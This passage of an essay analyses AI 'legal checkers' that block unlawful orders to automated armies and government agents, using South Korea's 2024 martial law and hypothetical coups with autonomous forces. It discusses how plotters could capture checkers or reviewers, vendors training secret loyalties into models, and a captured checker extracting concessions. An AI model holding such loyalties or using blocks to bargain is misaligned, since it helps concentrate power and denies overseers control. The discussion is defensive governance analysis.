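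This kind of refusal is not guaranteed. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) reports that the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade withheld live ammunition from his soldiers and told them to avoid civilians. The same brigade played a pivotal role in the military coup of December 1979, according to The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*.

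Many of those who refused some orders had obeyed others. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, sent troops to the Assembly but said he defied an order to drag lawmakers out because he judged it clearly illegal (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). In September 2026, a court sentenced him to nine years in prison, and four other commanders got between ten and eighteen years (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026).

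The case of Colonel Cho Sung-hyun is harder to judge. Hankyoreh21's *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026) reconstructs his night. He sent soldiers to the Assembly, and at 00:42 his general told him to have them pull the lawmakers out. He said yes, then called back about a minute later and asked the general to reconsider. He testified that he passed on a milder order, to clear a path for the special forces while they removed the lawmakers. At about 01:20, eighteen minutes after the Assembly had voted, he told fifty reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

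Cho received a medal in 2025. One special counsel declined to charge him because he had quickly ended the illegal situation he had caused. A second special counsel charged him in August 2026 and alleges that he kept ordering troops into the compound after the vote (최 (2026), in *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*). A checker that recorded each order and its answer would at least reduce disputes about what happened.

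Assembly staff, citizens and lawmakers helped stop Yoon, as did officers. *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026) gives a guard's account of holding on to two soldiers as they pushed past staff. Citizens gathered outside, and 190 lawmakers reached the chamber.

Having separate officers makes it more likely that someone will refuse an unlawful order. Suppose six officers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88 per cent (1 − 0.7⁶). If six copies of one AI model replace them, and all make the same decision, the chance falls to 30 per cent. A checker that catches 90 per cent of unlawful orders would make up for the loss, as long as nobody captured it.

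### Three orders to an automated army

Davidson describes three cases in which the soldiers are machines. In the first, General Rennick commands the III Armored Corps, made up of autonomous armoured vehicles, drones and robots, through a single AI system that needs no human to carry out his orders. He tells the system that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse the crowds gathering to protest.

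Under default-deny, the checker blocks the order and the corps stays where it is. Under default-allow, the result depends on whether everyone who has to sign the override is in the plot. Escalation works if the reviewers are honest and the person giving the order can't cut them off. An order to jam Congress's communications suggests that he would try, so the corps must stay in its barracks if the reviewers don't respond.

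A checker that examined each part of the order separately would also have good reason to doubt the general's explanation. Guarding buildings might protect a government from foreign agents, but it is hard to see how jamming the legislature would.

The second case adds the genuine but unsound memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose new head is secretly Rennick's associate. The memorandum concludes that the deployment would be lawful under the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops within the United States in some circumstances. The AI system has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act.

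If the checker has to accept the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions, it passes the order, so there is no deadlock and the army's choice among the three rules makes no difference. If the checker judges for itself and blocks the order, default-deny keeps the corps in barracks. Default-allow may fail, because a signed legal opinion is the sort of document that a conditional override would require. Escalation fails if the case goes to the Office of Legal Counsel and may succeed if it goes to a court.

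As with the troop order, the checker only needs to find out whether the President has authorised the deployment. The Act requires him to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, and a memorandum saying that a deployment would be lawful doesn't meet that requirement. The checker can look for the proclamation and ask the President's office over a channel that Rennick doesn't control. These checks wouldn't help if the President were part of the plot.

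Davidson's third case is set well into the future, when machines carry out every military order without question. Thousands of officers each command a different part of the force, so anyone who wants to use all of it needs many of them to cooperate. An AI system then receives a fully lawful order to merge these commands into one terminal. Whoever holds the terminal, whether the lawful commander or a thief, could direct the whole force.

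A legal checker should pass the order for the terminal. All three rules apply only after the checker blocks an order, so none of them applies here. The terminal also makes every later deadlock more dangerous, because one person now speaks for the whole institution. The order might have an honest reason, such as faster coordination against a foreign attack, but an army could get much of that speed by agreeing on responses in advance, without giving one person command of everything.

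The remedy has to come from the legislature. Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. If that were law, the merger would be illegal and the checker could block it. The limit would have to be low, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### What each rule does under capture

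In the table below, only one party is captured at a time and the other two are honest.

| Captured party | Default-deny | Default-allow | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | The block on their unlawful order stands | They sign an override | The reviewers uphold the block |
| Checker | Lawful orders stay blocked | The leaders override wrongful blocks | The reviewers lift wrongful blocks |
| Reviewers | Usually no effect | Usually no effect | They decide deadlocks to suit themselves |

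If plotters control the leadership, default-deny stops them unless they can replace the checker, deceive it or find humans to do the work. Default-allow fails as soon as they sign the order. Under escalation, honest reviewers uphold the block unless the plotters can isolate or intimidate them.

A captured checker does the most harm under default-deny, because it can stop an honest government from doing almost anything. It could even help a coup. If rebels seize a few tanks and drive them by hand, the government needs its own agents to stop them, and the checker could block that order. Under default-allow, the defence minister overrides the block within minutes. Under escalation, the reviewers can lift it, though perhaps too late.

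Captured reviewers usually have little influence where nobody has to consult them, but a corrupt judge can still lift a block under default-deny. Under default-allow, a captured parliamentary committee can ignore notices of overrides, so ministers would sign overrides more freely. Under escalation, captured reviewers could release an unlawful order that honest leaders mistakenly believed was legal, or keep a lawful one blocked.

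A serious plot would try to capture more than one party. If plotters control both the leaders and the checker, they win under every rule, because the checker passes their orders. Suppose plotters control the leaders in 5 per cent of cases, the checker in 2 per cent and the reviewers in 2 per cent, all independently:

| Plotters' aim | Default-deny | Default-allow | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out an unlawful order | Need leaders and checker: 0.1% | Need leaders: 5% | Need leaders, and either checker or reviewers: 0.2% |
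| Keep lawful orders blocked | Need checker: 2% | Leaders can always override: 0% | Need checker and reviewers: 0.04% |

Escalation does well on both aims because plotters always need to capture two parties. But captures are rarely independent. If captured leaders install their own checker half the time, the chance of an unlawful order getting through under default-deny rises from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent. In that case, who appoints the checker matters nearly as much as the choice of rule.

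### Bargaining over the default

A party that can't legally give orders can still shape them if it benefits from inaction. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed level called the *reversion point*.

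Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend *m*, dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and would get a lower amount *r* after a rejection. She accepts any budget at least as close to *m* as *r* is. An official who wants to spend as much as possible can therefore get

$$b_{\max} = 2m - r$$

If an approver wants to spend 100 and rejecting a proposal would leave spending at 90, the proposer can get 110. If rejection would leave spending at 40, he can get 160. The proposer gains power when rejection hurts the approver more, even though she still wants to spend 100.

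A checker that reports honestly on the law doesn't bargain, but someone who has captured it can. Suppose the ministry in the benefits case could lawfully suspend any number of households up to 40,000 and wants to suspend them all, but the person who controls the checker prefers 5,000. Under default-deny, the reversion point is zero suspensions, so by the same formula that person will accept up to 10,000, and the ministry has to settle for 10,000. Under default-allow, the ministry suspends all 40,000.

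The flood order gives a captured checker much more leverage, because the town floods if the order stays blocked. The checker's operator could demand that the agency spare a friend's farm and flood two others instead, and the agency would probably agree. A court-approved fallback, such as opening the gate by 60 per cent, reduces this leverage because the town will be safe even if the agency refuses the demand. The operator should also have to publish its legal reasons with every block, and should have no power to propose conditions.

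If the head of the checker's office retires and the government and legislature can't agree on a successor, the reversion point determines who gains from the deadlock. If the agents then run unchecked, the government gains by rejecting every candidate. If they stop, the legislature's majority can shut down the ministries by doing the same. If the old head stays on, his supporters gain from delay. From January 2017, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, went more than five years without enough members to decide cases. The least bad default is probably a deputy chosen in advance by a different body, with a short term that nobody can extend.

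Updates to the checker's model need the same treatment, because an operator that can change the model overnight can change how it reads every statute. The previous version should keep running until an outside auditor has tested the new one on decided cases. If the old version has a dangerous security flaw, the spare checker can take over during the test.

### The vendor, the regulator and the judge

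Default-deny can shift power from an elected government to the company that builds the checker, the regulator that sets its threshold or the judge who can lift its blocks. Whoever controls a block that nobody can lift can choose which party's policies take effect, even though they can't use it to raise an army. Refusing an order can also help bring down a government, as in the earlier example of the rebels' tanks.

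The objection is strongest against the vendor. Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies the most likely source of secret loyalties, especially once AI does most of the work of building new AI systems and few employees are left to notice. Buying the checker from a second company may not help if both companies used the same developer's AI to build their models. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop functions the department considered authorised. Whatever the merits of that dispute, this is therefore a reasonable worry about any vendor.

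To limit the vendor's power, auditors can inspect the model, its training data and its training code. They can then record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and keep copies in several places, so that anyone can detect later tampering. The fingerprint won't reveal a loyalty that the vendor trained into the model beforehand, so the vendor shouldn't also operate the checker, and reviewers should be able to lift a block without the vendor's help.

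A regulator is easier to hold accountable than a company, but a government can appoint loyalists to run it. A single judge is hard to dismiss, but one eccentric or corrupt judge could decide what every ministry may do. These risks are a good reason to give blocks further review, but they don't justify letting the government lift a block alone, since in a coup the government may be the party that needs stopping.

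Giving reviewers the final word creates a similar problem. Forethought notes that if AI systems fully deferred to a committee on what the rules mean, the committee could stage a coup. Courts don't have that power today, because the army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the right to govern. Forethought suggests that AI systems might instead predict what the committee would say if its members were of sound mind and acting in good faith, though it concedes that this is less well defined. A simpler limit is to let reviewers decide only whether a particular blocked order may proceed. They could never give orders themselves, and a few orders, such as one to arrest the legislature, would stay blocked whatever they decided.

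### Testing the safeguards

**Separate appointment** means that the government can't choose the people who check it. Suppose a five-member board runs the checker, and one seat opens every two years. Even if a new government filled every seat that opened, it would need between four and six years to appoint a majority. If another body chose some of the members, the government would need longer. The protection disappears if the government can dismiss members at will, as the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* might allow, or if one party controls every body that appoints them.

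**Requiring several approvals** stops a lone plotter. For large autonomous forces, Forethought suggests requiring several senior officials to approve orders, and possibly letting a court veto them. Suppose each official has an independent 10 per cent chance of joining a plot. If three named officials must all approve, the chance that all three join is 0.1 per cent. If any three of nine can approve, the chance that at least three join rises to about 5 per cent. Deputies who can approve orders make it easier to reach someone in a real emergency, but each one gives the plotter another person to recruit.

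Forethought proposes instead that lower-ranking officers each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can command the whole force only through them. This keeps officers like Colonel Kim and Colonel Cho in the system. It is also slower, which is why a government might order the merger in Davidson's third case.

**Notice to another branch** worked in South Korea because President Yoon announced martial law on television. He didn't send the Assembly the notice that the constitution requires. Improve the News' *South Korea's 2024 Martial Law Crisis* explains that the president must notify the Assembly of martial law and lift it if a majority votes for repeal. A plotter with an automated army needn't announce anything, so the checker should send the notice itself, before the agent acts and over a network that the army can't jam. Forethought proposes automatic alerts to courts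 or congressional committees when government AI behaves suspiciously.

Notice is useful only if its recipients can act on it. Chile's legislature received the president's decrees of insistence but couldn't agree on a remedy. South Korea's legislature could end martial law with one vote, but its members first had to get into the building, and soldiers were already inside when some of them arrived. A legislature that expects to face machines should be able to meet elsewhere or vote remotely.

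**Randomly drawn panels** make it harder to know whom to bribe. Suppose plotters control 10 of a country's 100 eligible judges. If three judges hear each case and the majority decides, a random panel has a captured majority 2.6 per cent of the time. If they control 40 judges, that rises to 35 per cent, so random selection can't protect a court system that a government has already filled with its supporters. The first ruling also has to stand unless the facts change. With 10 captured judges, a plotter who could resubmit an order ten times would have about a 23 per cent chance of drawing a captured majority at least once.

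Somebody has to run the lottery for a deadlock panel, so it should use a public method that both sides can check afterwards. Poland's justice ministry began assigning court cases by computer in 2018 and for several years resisted demands to publish the algorithm.

Overrides that expire help against abuses that take time. If an interior ministry uses an emergency override to read people's messages, the agent stops after 72 hours unless the legislature renews the permission. South Korea's lawmakers had to vote to end martial law. If it had needed their renewal instead, it would have expired even if soldiers had kept them from voting. The government must not be able to sign a new override on the same grounds when the old one expires.

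An expiry date on emergency powers is little help if a coup takes six hours, and its value also depends on who can renew them. The decree that suspended civil liberties in Germany after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 had no end date and lasted until 1945. The Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire in 1937, but by then the Reichstag consisted of his supporters, who renewed it.

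Determined leaders may remove any of these safeguards in advance. Forethought replies that many people who seize power are opportunists who act when they find an easy opening and might otherwise never try. Dismissing a board, rewriting a statute or replacing a checker also takes time and gives everyone else warning.

### Enforcing a bad law faithfully

A checker that works perfectly can still serve a tyrant if it accepts his decrees as valid law. In South Korea, Yoon issued a martial law decree that purported to have the force of law, then ordered the police chief to arrest lawmakers for violating it. A checker that treated the decree as valid would have approved the arrests. Colonel Ryu avoided this mistake by asking whether the declaration itself was constitutional. A checker has to test the constitutionality of any new decree, particularly one that gives its signer more power.

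A legal checker doesn't prevent repression if the constitution permits it, or if captured courts have ruled that it does. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, federal marshals had to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1859. A checker that applied the law faithfully would have approved an order to seize a fugitive and blocked a marshal's order to let her go. Some people who escaped owed their freedom to officials and citizens who broke the law or enforced it badly, and an obedient AI agent with such a checker would have done neither.

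A legislature could reduce this danger by having the checker apply international human-rights law as well, but a repressive legislature would repeal that instruction. Letting the checker refuse whatever it considers unjust would give its operator power over policy that a legal checker is not supposed to have. It is safer to keep enough people in the police, the army and the courts that a cruel law can't be enforced without their cooperation.
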